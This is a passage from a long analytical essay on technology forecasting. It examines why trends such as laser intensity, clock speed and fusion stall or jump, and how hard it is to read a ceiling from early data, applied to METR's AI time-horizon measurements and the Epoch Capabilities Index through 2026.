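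The rules give different predictions once production grows more slowly. Suppose every doubling of total production cuts a product's cost by 20%. If production doubles every three years, the cost falls by about 7% a year. If the doubling time lengthens to seven years, the cost falls by only about 3% a year, which is a stall even though each doubling still brings the same saving. The tests can't show how often this happens, because annual production rarely fell much in the database, and Nagy and colleagues had too few cases in which it stopped growing exponentially.

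### Few smooth S-curves

Sood and Tellis (2010) found in *Demystifying Disruption* that most technologies don't follow the pattern suggested by the logistic curve, in which improvement slows only near a ceiling. They studied all 36 platform technologies in seven markets, rather than picking cases that suited a theory. Each platform technology is based on its own scientific principle, so incandescent and LED lighting count as two.

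Most of the 36 technologies went through many periods without improvement, followed by large spurts, rather than improving smoothly or following an S-curve. Gas-discharge lamps, for example, did not improve for almost 20 years and lost their lead to arc-discharge lamps. Then a single large improvement put them ahead again. A forecaster who had fitted an S-curve during those 20 years would have concluded that the technology was mature.

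Flat periods seem to be common even in a sample that nobody selected for them, so the cases AI Impacts collected are not merely oddities. But we can't tell much from a flat period about whether progress has ended for good. Sood and Tellis don't report how many years their technologies spent improving between stops, so their results can't replace the 4%.

### Technologies missing from the data

None of these datasets is a fair sample of everything people have tried to improve. Nagy and colleagues included a technology only if they could find at least ten unbroken years of data on both cost and production, so a product abandoned after five years could not qualify. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, another large collection, has a similar bias because researchers gathered most of its data by looking for long performance series wherever they could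 find them.

A forecaster can extend a trend only if the technology has already improved for a while, so the relevant comparison is with other technologies that did so. Leaving out technologies that failed from the start is therefore a less serious omission than leaving out those that improved and then stopped.

Farmer and Lafond probably left out some technologies that stopped improving. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, because their costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. According to AI Impacts, American nuclear power was getting steadily cheaper in the 1960s, before construction costs rose dramatically. The exclusion was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster in the 1960s could not have known that nuclear power would not meet this criterion.

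Their sample is also skewed toward chemicals and metals, which make up 39 of the 53 technologies they kept. The chemical data come largely from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. If a chemical's price stopped falling in 1975, a series from that book would end too early to show it.

The different measures may explain the rest of the disagreement. Heninger's series measure physical performance, such as speed, height or efficiency, whereas the price datasets measure what a unit costs. Price trends may be more durable because nearly every manufacturer gains from making a product more cheaply, while few people need a faster land speed record. The price of synthetic genes shows that price trends can stall too. A 4% annual risk of a plateau is a sensible starting point for a performance record, but it is probably too high for the price of a product with growing sales.

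### Jumps in the other direction

Progress can also speed up abruptly. Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts looked for sudden leaps in 37 trends. They found ten events that each clearly brought more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate, and five that clearly brought between ten and a hundred years' worth. For example, chemists took about a thousand years to raise the power of explosives, by weight, from half to twice that of TNT, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Messages took more than a week to cross the Atlantic by ship until 1858, when the first telegraph cable could send a short one within hours.

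AI Impacts, which lists 38 trends on the study's main page, calculates that jumps this large and clear occurred about once per thousand years in the average trend. That makes plateaus roughly forty times as common. But a century of progress in one step is a much stricter test than five flat years, and some of the trends go back thousands of years. The researchers also chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so jumps are probably even rarer in technology generally.

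Whether a trend contains a large jump also depends on what it measures. If the less clear cases are included, 11 of the 16 trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships, contained a jump equal to more than a century of progress. There were no such jumps in the six trends that measured how well a product did its main job, such as how much cotton one person could gin in a day.

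A jump can lead to a plateau. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It ran at a loss for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years. Shipbuilders may have spent much of that time catching up with a single ship that was far too big for its market, even though the period looks like failure on a chart. Grace saw the same pattern in the pyramids, where a rapid series of records preceded the four-thousand-year plateau.

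Forecasters who allow for stalls but not for jumps will therefore tend to underestimate progress. In AI Impacts' sample, large and clear jumps accounted for 14% of the average trend's total progress.

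## Why progress stops, and why it sometimes restarts

A yearly stall risk of 4% combines stalls with very different causes, including world wars, physical limits and falling demand. The cause matters when forecasting a single technology, because it affects how suddenly progress stops, how long the stall lasts and whether anyone could have predicted it. Six causes account for most of the stalls described so far: a physical limit, a design that engineers have already optimized, a next step that can't be divided into smaller ones, a lack of paying customers, the loss of funding or permission, and research effort that has stopped growing. Several of these often occur together, as they did in fusion.

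### Physical limits and exhausted designs

A physical limit is the easiest cause of a stall to foresee, because physicists can often calculate it. No message can travel faster than light, which would take about 37 milliseconds to go from New York to London and back in a vacuum. A cable that opened in 2015, mainly for financial traders, takes about 59 milliseconds. No future technology can cut that delay by much more than a third. Forecasters can look for this kind of stall by checking how close the best result already is to the limit.

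Many technologies stop far below any such ceiling. A heat engine can turn at most a fraction

$$1 - \frac{T_c}{T_h}$$

of its heat into work, where $T_h$ and $T_c$ are the temperatures of its hot and cold sides in kelvin. This is the Carnot limit, which AI Impacts gives as an example of a physical limit that might end a trend. With steam at 540 °C and cooling water at 30 °C, it comes to 63%. But when the average efficiency of steam power plants stopped rising around 1960, American plants were turning only about a third of their heat into electricity. Hotter steam would have helped, but it weakened the steels that utilities could afford.

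Devendra Sahal, whose 1981 book supplied some of AI Impacts' data, used the term "technological guidepost" for the basic design that underlies a technology. The design's few essential features stay fixed while engineers make many small improvements. Progress stops when they have found the best version of the design, and restarts when someone introduces a new one.

Particle accelerators fit this description well. AI Impacts sees three S-curves in their record energy, from about 1930 to 1945, 1945 to 1970 and 1970 to 2010. Each slowed because the existing designs gave diminishing returns. Before the last of these curves, physicists mostly fired a beam at a stationary target, which wastes most of the energy on pushing the debris forward. The energy left for making new particles is roughly

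$$E_{\text{cm}} \approx \sqrt{2mc^2E}$$

where $E$ is the energy of each particle in the beam and $mc^2$ the energy contained in the mass of a target particle. Doubling the useful energy therefore takes a beam four times as energetic. If two beams collide head-on, the useful energy is simply $2E$. In 1971 CERN, the European physics laboratory, opened a collider that brought together two proton beams of about 31 gigaelectronvolts each, for a total of 62. A single beam hitting a stationary target would have needed about 2,000.

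Anyone who knew the square-root formula could see that the old design was reaching its limits, because each gain required a disproportionately bigger machine. Tokamaks had much the same problem by the 1990s. But recognizing this problem doesn't let us predict when a replacement will arrive.

### Steps that engineers can't take in parts

Optical fibres also improved through successive generations of designs. Most new generations required one significant change, but the fourth required three at once. AI Impacts gives this as the reason progress paused for five years from 1985. The fibres then caught up with their old trend.

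Some simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose each of three changes takes two years on average, with the same chance of success at any moment, and three teams work on them in parallel. If each change is useful alone, the first improvement arrives after eight months on average. If nothing improves until all three are ready, the average wait is

$$2\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3}\right) \approx 3.7 \text{ years}$$

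and the whole gain then arrives together. The teams do the same work in both cases, but in the second a chart shows a plateau followed by a jump.

A stall of this kind is likely when the next advance is planned as a single large project, or as several parts that are useless without one another. ITER is an extreme example, because building a tenth of it would not have given its partners a tenth of the benefit.

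### Customers, budgets and permission

The land speed record stopped rising when the Second World War began and industry turned to weapons. Engines kept improving during the war, and military aircraft soon had jets, but AI Impacts notes that private buyers could not easily get jet engines until after the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and two years of very fast progress followed. AI Impacts suggests that somebody might have built a jet car sooner if the record had mattered more. Hardly anyone needs a car faster than the record holder's, and even the most expensive record cars cost only millions or tens of millions of dollars.

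To anticipate this cause, a forecaster has to estimate how much the next improvement would be worth to whoever pays for it. Kelley did this for antibodies in 2009 and correctly expected companies to put less effort into raising titers. An improvement's value can also change even if the technology doesn't. For instance, falling fuel prices make a fuel-efficient tractor less valuable.

Governments can stop progress even where customers exist. According to AI Impacts, stricter safety regulation ended the fall in the cost of American nuclear plants. It is hard to predict exactly when a government will make such a decision, but we can see beforehand which technologies are vulnerable because they depend on one regulator's approval or one government's budget.

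Progress lost this way seldom comes back quickly. Legislators find it easier to pass a restriction than to repeal one. Investors move their money elsewhere. Students choose other careers, and that takes longer to undo. AI Impacts found only one case, the land speed record, in which faster growth followed a pause with an outside cause. Advocates of nuclear power hope that looser rules would cut costs about tenfold, back to 1960s levels, but they don't expect plants to become as cheap as they would be if the old trend had continued.

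### When research effort stops growing

A trend can also fade while everyone keeps working as hard as before. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, argue that steady percentage growth takes more and more researchers. In their model, the growth rate of a technology is

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \alpha\,\frac{S^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

Here $A$ is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and $\dot A/A$ is its yearly growth rate. $S$ is research effort, counted in researchers, and $\alpha$ is a constant. If researchers duplicate one another's work, $\lambda$ is less than 1. If $\beta$ is above zero, each percentage point of growth takes more effort as the technology advances.

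The growth rate stays constant only if the top of the fraction grows as fast as the bottom. If effort grows at a rate $n$ and the technology at a rate $g_0$, this requires $\lambda n = \beta g_0$. Now suppose that effort stops growing but does not fall. The top of the fraction is then fixed while the bottom keeps rising, so the growth rate $g$ shrinks according to $dg/dt = -\beta g^2$. The solution, after replacing $\beta g_0$ with $\lambda n$, is

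$$g(t) = \frac{g_0}{1 + \lambda n t}$$

Growth falls to half its old rate after $1/(\lambda n)$ years, to a third after twice as long, and never quite to zero.

Transistors provide realistic numbers. Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Between 1971 and 2014, density grew by a steady 35% a year on a logarithmic scale, doubling every two years, while research effort grew by about 6.7% a year. With $\lambda = 1$, that makes $\beta$ about 0.19. If effort had then stayed at its 2014 level, the growth rate would have halved over 15 years, and density would have risen about 37-fold in that time instead of 180-fold. A forecast based on the earlier trend would have been too high by a factor of about five, even though growth slowed gradually.

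The halving time depends on how fast effort had been growing, not on how fast the technology improved. If effort had doubled every year and then levelled off, the growth rate would halve within about a year and a half, quickly enough to count as an abrupt stall. Cuts act even faster, since with $\lambda = 1$, halving the number of researchers immediately halves the growth rate.

When the next improvement requires a machine that nobody has built, progress stops abruptly, without a gradual slowdown that would give forecasters time to adjust. Researchers may keep their jobs and budgets, but the record stays where it is until the machine starts operating.

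Guzey, Rischel and colleagues object in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the transistor result depends on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues assume that each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, the same data would show researchers becoming about 64,000 times more productive. According to the blog Slate Star Codex, Michael Webb, who co-wrote the original paper, replies that a new material that makes transistors 5% smaller in one dimension lets a maker fit about 5% more on a chip, whether the chip held a hundred before or a million.

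Webb's answer seems right for chips. The dispute matters little for forecasting anyway, because a forecaster wants to know how much effort constant percentage growth requires, however an idea is defined. Guzey and colleagues agree that this effort has almost certainly risen. Their objection to the size of the increase is stronger. The figure of 18 includes all research at the main chip companies, and a narrower count by Bloom and colleagues themselves gives only 8. With that figure, growth would take about 21 years to halve, so the slowdown would be even more gradual.

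Chips may not be typical. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, matched patents to all private employers in the United States and found that patents per dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. Patents are a poor proxy for percentage growth in a particular measure, so this finding doesn't overturn the transistor result, but it is a reason not to assume the same $\beta$ everywhere.

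An exponential trend that relies on exponentially growing effort seems bound to slow eventually, because a field can't employ more researchers than there are people. Headcounts and research budgets give advance warning of this. Slate Star Codex calls the argument for a slowdown reasonable but doesn't accept its conclusion, because people who declared such trends impossible to sustain have often been wrong. In 1970, a chip with a million transistors would have seemed impossible. The shortage of people would also matter less if AI systems learned to do the research.

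### Processor clock speed

A processor works in regular cycles, and its clock speed is the number of cycles per second. Intel's 8086 ran at 5 million cycles per second, or 5 megahertz, when it appeared in 1978. By late 2002 the company's fastest desktop chip ran at 3.06 gigahertz, about 600 times as fast, an average increase of 31% a year. The top speed then rose to only 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, 4.4 in 2014 and 6.2 in 2024, which is barely double the 2002 speed. On a logarithmic scale, clock speed has grown at about an eighth of its earlier pace since 2002. The slowdown took about two years, so the stall was abrupt, and clock speed has very nearly plateaued since.

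The cause was heat. The power that a transistor uses for switching is roughly

$$P = CV^2f$$

where $C$ is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch it), $V$ the voltage and $f$ the clock speed. For decades, chip makers shrank every dimension of a transistor by about 30% with each new generation. Capacitance and voltage fell by 30% too, while clock speed rose by about 40%. Each transistor then used half as much power and took up half the area, so a square millimetre of chip got no hotter. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM had set out this rule in 1974.

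Voltage stopped falling in the mid-2000s. A transistor is a switch that never turns off completely, and the lower the voltage at which it switches on, the more current leaks through when it is off. This leakage grows exponentially, so past a certain point lowering the voltage wastes more power than it saves. With the voltage fixed, each new generation of transistor is 40% faster but uses as much power as the last in half the area, so the heat per square millimetre doubles.

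In 2001 Pat Gelsinger, then a senior Intel executive, warned that if the trend continued, chips would within a few years give off as much heat for their size as a nuclear reactor. Intel kept raising clock speeds anyway, then cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz chip in 2004.

Transistors kept shrinking, and the density measured by Bloom and colleagues grew at its old rate for another decade. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on each chip. Kressel argues in *Innovation in computer systems continues at a high pace* that other innovations will keep increasing computing power even as transistors approach the physical limits on how small they can get.

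More cores are only a partial substitute for a faster clock, because they help only when a program can split its work. If a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, no number of cores can make the program more than ten times faster. Extending the trend in 2002 therefore gave a good forecast of total computing power but a bad one of the speed of a single long calculation.

### Peak laser intensity

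Lasers raised the record for light intensity very quickly until 1976, when the 19-year plateau in AI Impacts' data began.

Most of the early gains came from shorter pulses. A joule of light delivered in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second) has a power of a gigawatt. The same joule delivered in a picosecond, a thousandth of that time, has a power of a thousand gigawatts. In his Nobel lecture, Mourou (2018) describes how pulses shrank from microseconds to nanoseconds and then to picoseconds and less. But the shortest pulses carried little energy, and physicists could not amplify them without distorting them.

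Very intense light changes the way the glass or crystal in a laser amplifier bends it, so the bright centre of a beam acts like a lens and the beam focuses itself. This ruins the beam, and at still higher intensities the light breaks chemical bonds and damages the amplifier, as Gallmann explains in *Strickland and Mourou recognized for invention of chirped-pulse amplification*. According to Physics Today's *Half of Nobel Prize in Physics honors the inventors*, these problems limited peak intensity to tens of gigawatts per square centimetre. A wider beam could carry more power, but it needed larger and more expensive optics.

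Donna Strickland, a graduate student at the University of Rochester, and her adviser Gérard Mourou found a way around the problem in 1985. A short pulse contains many colours. Their technique, chirped pulse amplification, first delays some colours more than others, which stretches the pulse by a factor of up to 10,000 and reduces its power by the same factor. The amplifier can then add energy safely. Finally, a pair of gratings outside the amplifier delays the leading colours until the others catch up. A picosecond pulse stretched to 10 nanoseconds becomes a picosecond pulse again, now with the added energy.

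The barrier came from how much light an amplifier could tolerate, although it had looked like a law of nature. A forecaster in 1980 could have known that the physical limit on the intensity of light was far higher. Predicting when someone would find a way around the barrier was much harder, even though radar engineers had been stretching and compressing radio pulses for a similar reason for decades.

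Inventing the technique took nine of the 19 years, and the record was not broken until about ten years later, in 1995. Some of that second delay may come from gaps in the list of records, since laser power was already rising again by the late 1980s.

### Is one open route enough?

Gwern Branwen, who writes about technology and statistics, argues in *Technology Forecasting* that pessimists often wrongly conclude that a goal is out of reach because one step looks impossible. A machine fails if any essential part fails, but the goal is still possible if some other machine would work. The Wright brothers' critics could have correctly said that the brothers' methods would never reproduce the flight of birds, but people fly anyway, by balloon, propeller, jet and rocket. Similarly, proving that one technology will level off doesn't prove that the overall trend will. Vacuum tubes could not keep shrinking,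 but transistors replaced them and computers kept improving.

If there are five independent routes to a goal and each has a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^5 \approx 67\%$$

The result depends on the routes being independent. Suppose all five need the same new material, which researchers have a 50% chance of finding, and each route would have a 40% chance of working once they found it. Each still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 46%. Branwen accepts that the argument fails when physics rules out the goal itself or when every route passes through the same bottleneck.

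The argument is much weaker as a guide to timing. Lasers did need only one new route, but it did not appear until 1985. The record temperature for superconductors stood for 27 years, although a material that worked at room temperature would have been very valuable. Hydrogen sulfide broke the record in 2015, but it superconducts only at more than a million times atmospheric pressure, so it is useless for power lines. Lasers offered another route to fusion and beat the tokamaks' best $Q$, but only after 24 years, and the machine that did it is even less suited to making electricity.

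Money matters as much as the number of routes. Branwen's best examples are the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which could afford to try several approaches at once. The human altitude record was set on an Apollo flight in 1970 and stood for at least 53 years. Engineers knew how to send people that far, but no government paid to do it again for decades after Apollo ended.

These cases overrepresent stalls, because a quick switch from one design to the next doesn't show up as a pause in a chart of progress. Nobody has counted how often an alternative arrived in time. Whether progress stalls probably depends most on whether a replacement already works when the old design reaches its limit. Engineers had working transistors while they were still building computers from vacuum tubes, and multi-core chips went on sale within a year or so of clock speeds levelling off. In 1976, by contrast,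 no laser laboratory had a way to amplify the shortest pulses.

Branwen also applied the argument to DNA, betting that scientists would learn to write whole human genomes before they managed iterated embryo selection, which means breeding many generations of embryos in the laboratory by turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back. Embryo selection of this kind probably has only one workable procedure, while DNA can be built in many ways, so he expected synthesis to progress "like a metronome". He may still win the bet, but the price of genes has stopped falling twice since 2007, the second time even as enzymatic synthesis was becoming another way to make DNA.

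## Whether a coming stall shows in the curve

The causes of past stalls would matter less to forecasters if the data showed signs of the next one. A measure approaching a ceiling might start to bend early enough for a forecaster to fit an S-curve and estimate the ceiling. In February 2026 three researchers tried this with the best-known series on AI progress and found that the bend might already have occurred. Models tested since then have far exceeded the ceiling implied by the researchers' best-fitting curve. The mathematics of S-curves explains why such estimates are so fragile.

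### Reading a ceiling from early data

A logistic curve with ceiling $L$, early growth rate $k$ and midpoint $t_0$ starts out close to the exponential $E_t = L e^{k(t-t_0)}$. The two are related by

$$x_t = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t-t_0)}} = \frac{E_t}{1 + E_t/L}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{x_t}{E_t} = 1 - \frac{x_t}{L}$$

The percentage gap between the curves therefore equals the percentage of the ceiling already reached. A measure at 1% of its ceiling is 1% below the exponential, and few measures of technology are accurate enough to show so small a gap. This table compares an exponential that doubles every year with two logistic curves that start out almost the same.

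| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 64 |
| 9 | 512 | 339 | 509 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 3,935 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 24,681 |

For six years the three columns differ by at most 6%. By year 15 the exponential is 34 times as high as the lower logistic curve.

Small errors in the data make this worse. Three equally spaced points determine a logistic curve. Suppose a forecaster has the exact values for years 0 and 3 on the curve with a ceiling of 1,000, but a slightly wrong value for year 6.

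| Error in the year-6 value | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|
| −10% | 290 |
| −5% | 470 |
| none | 1,000 |
| +4% | 6,100 |
| +4.8% | 220,000 |
| +5% | no ceiling |

More data points would help, but measurements of AI have errors much larger than 5%.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, introduced its best-known measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Each model then attempts every task several times. METR assumes that the probability of success falls with the length of the task as

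$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ the model's time horizon and $\beta$ the steepness of the fall. This S-curve describes how one model copes with longer tasks, so it implies nothing about whether progress will level off. The 80% time horizon is $h/4^{1/\beta}$, or a quarter of the 50% time horizon when $\beta$ is 1. Both measure the difficulty of a task and not how long the model works on it, which is usually much less.

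| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hours | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
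| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), the source of the first five rows, gives doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Part of this acceleration depends on the choice of tasks. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, estimates for older models fell and those for newer ones rose, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

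In November 2026, METR published another version with longer and more open-ended tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, longer than the 89 days METR gave in January. But METR changed the tasks and corrected its calculations in between, so the difference is not good evidence of a slowdown.

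METR fits an exponential to these values. The notes to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* give two reasons for rejecting a logistic curve: METR has seen no sign of slowing, and small differences in early data can produce very different ceilings.

### A predicted slowdown in 2026

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, challenged that choice. They fitted a single logistic curve to METR's original estimates for 15 models that had been among the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's midpoint was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

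A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. METR's original estimates for o3 and Grok 4, which were released shortly before and after the midpoint, were 94 and 109 minutes, so the ceiling must be near 200 minutes.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which progress comes from two technologies:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b\,(1 + \gamma_2\, r)$$

Here $b$ is the ability of the underlying language model and $r$ is the benefit of training it to reason, which means working through a problem in steps before answering. Each follows a separate logistic curve over time, and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are constants. The idea is that language models improved quickly until further scaling became too expensive, and that reasoning, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024, then kept the overall trend going. The midpoints of the fitted curves were 21 November 2024 for the language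 models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. This two-part forecast stays close to METR's until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

They support the idea with a theorem about a product of $k$ logistic curves whose midpoints are evenly spaced, a distance $\alpha$ apart. Before the first midpoint the product grows like $e^{kx}$, where $x$ is time. Between the first and the last it is roughly

$$f(x) \approx \exp\left(-\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(k - \frac{x}{\alpha}\right)^2\right)$$

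and after the last it stays within a factor of four of its ceiling. Each curve adds one unit to the growth rate until about its midpoint and almost nothing afterwards, so the growth rate falls step by step from $k$ to zero. With many components, each step is a small share of the total and would be hard to see in noisy data. Progress then depends on new technologies arriving to replace those that have levelled off.

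The theorem doesn't match METR's series very well, because it only allows growth to slow, while METR's doubling time got shorter. The two-part model can speed up before it slows, because reasoning enters as $1 + \gamma_2 r$, which adds little growth at first and more later.

New measurements soon contradicted the single logistic curve. In December 2025, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 289 minutes on the original tasks, but the 15 models do not include it. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as the paper, and its estimated time horizon of 12 hours is more than three times the implied ceiling. Even the lower end of its confidence interval is well above 200 minutes.

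The two-part model takes longer to test because it matched METR's trend until July. At the model's midpoint in June 2026, reasoning would have half its eventual effect, so the time horizon could only roughly double after that if the language models had nearly stopped improving. With a seven-month doubling time, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes would have grown to about 5.5 hours by then, which implies a ceiling of around 11 hours. Mythos Preview exceeded that ceiling before the slowdown was due, and a 40-hour working week is more than three times the ceiling.

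METR's seven-month trend was also too low, reaching only about nine and a half hours by November 2026, but the forecast by Ge and colleagues, which had a ceiling, was further off. They had presented it as a plausible alternative rather than a firm prediction, and they called continued exponential growth plausible too. A plateau could still come later than they expected.

### Why the better fit did not forecast better

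The single logistic curve fit the past data far better than the other two models. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 204 for the two-part model and 340 for METR's exponential. With time horizons in minutes, those are typical errors of about 5, 14 and 18 minutes.

Ge and colleagues themselves call the comparison unfair. They chose the logistic curve to minimise squared errors in minutes, whereas METR chose its exponential to minimise errors in the logarithm of the time horizon. Squared errors in minutes depend almost entirely on the newest models. A 10% error in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon of 173 minutes adds about 300 to the sum of squares. Giving GPT-3.5 a time horizon of four minutes instead of half a minute is an eightfold error, but it adds only 12.

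Another of their results shows how much the fitting method matters. They also tried a two-part model made of exponentials, and its error was 2,875, more than eight times that of METR's exponential. But this model becomes a plain exponential when $\gamma_2$ is close to zero, so it could have matched METR's curve if they had fitted it to the same score. They fitted it to the AI models' success rates on tasks instead, so we can't tell from the errors which shape is right.

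Even a fair comparison on past data would favour flexible curves. A polynomial with 15 coefficients can pass exactly through 15 points and still be useless for predicting the next one. A better test is to hide some of the data and predict it from the rest, as Farmer and Lafond did with their 53 cost histories. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) hid one family of related tasks at a time and predicted how each AI model would do on them. The best predictions came from a version that gives every model the same slope $\beta$, even though separate slopes can always fit the known results at least as well. Separate slopes predicted less well because, like the polynomial, they fitted noise. This test covered predictions about other tasks, not future models.

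### When a test runs out of hard tasks

A test that has become too easy can make steady progress look like a stall. Suppose every task in a test takes an hour and $\beta$ is 1. METR's formula then gives a success rate of $h/(h+1)$, where $h$ is the time horizon in hours. As the time horizon doubles from 1 hour to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the score rises from 50% to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%, so the gain per doubling shrinks from 17 points to 3. Leading AI benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND.

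The time horizon has no maximum score, so when its tasks become too easy, the estimates get noisier instead of flattening out. The set METR used until November 2026 has roughly 230 tasks, none of which takes a person more than 30 hours. METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and the other 26 times are estimates. METR calls time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with this set.

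If a model solves most of the long tasks, there is little data on the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%. The estimate then depends heavily on the assumed curve. METR recalculated the time horizon of Opus 4.6 as if it had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimate fell from 12 hours to 9 despite the better record, because the fitted curve no longer had to be shallow enough to allow for failures on easy tasks. Excluding tasks with public content lowered it to 7 hours and 11 minutes.

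METR's March 2026 correction also concerned the slope. METR had penalized steep curves in its calculation, which inflated the time horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty lowered recent time horizons by up to 20%. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 includes this correction.

So much noise could hide a real stall. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 covers a twelvefold range, equal to more than a year of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. Progress could have stopped in February 2026 without the next few estimates showing it. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the intervals suggest, because all models attempt much the same tasks and some errors cancel.

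Noise can also make progress appear to accelerate. In April 2026 the journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote that nobody could tell whether the recent speed-up was real or a statistical artifact (Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). The November results make it less likely that the speed-up is only an artifact, since they include much longer tasks and the reported doubling time is still far below seven months.

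### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A second measure reduces the dependence on one set of tasks. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index jointly estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty, so harder tests can replace older ones once the best models score near the maximum on them. Epoch estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

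In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam writes that five points correspond to about one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that conversion, the two rates amount to a doubling every 4.3 and 3.7 months, close to the 3.6 months reported for METR's new series. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the conversion is based on models that METR measured.

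The index already works like a logarithmic scale, because equal gains in points correspond to equal ratios in time horizon. A stall would mean a gain of fewer than 7 points a year for at least five years. If a stall began at the end of 2026, nobody could confirm it until the end of 2031.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that AI improvement has no scale on which every unit is the same size, as every degree is on the Celsius scale. If he is right, a gain of 14 points a year can't show that AI in general is improving steadily. We can still ask whether a particular measure has stalled, but the answer may not apply to other measures.

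The choice of models also changes the shape of the curve. After an 11-week investigation of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, METR estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, on Anthropic's own version of the index (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. Looking only at public models could also hide a stall, because a company might keep releasing better models for some months after its internal progress had slowed.

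Measures of real work are less consistent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's coding agents completed research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A METR-style curve through these figures gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. But the 80% time horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16.

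The 80% figures are rough, because they lie far outside the two ranges. As the agents improved, employees may also have given them harder work. Naam, who used more of OpenAI's data and adjusted for faulty tasks, also gets 16 minutes and finds slow growth since June. Whether progress at OpenAI was fast or nearly flat therefore depends on the success rate one requires.

Success is even harder to track on tasks that software can't check automatically. In METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Epoch tried six models on its own everyday work, and none met its standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). These results show low ability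 at one moment, and only repeated tests could show a stall.

### Trends or causes?

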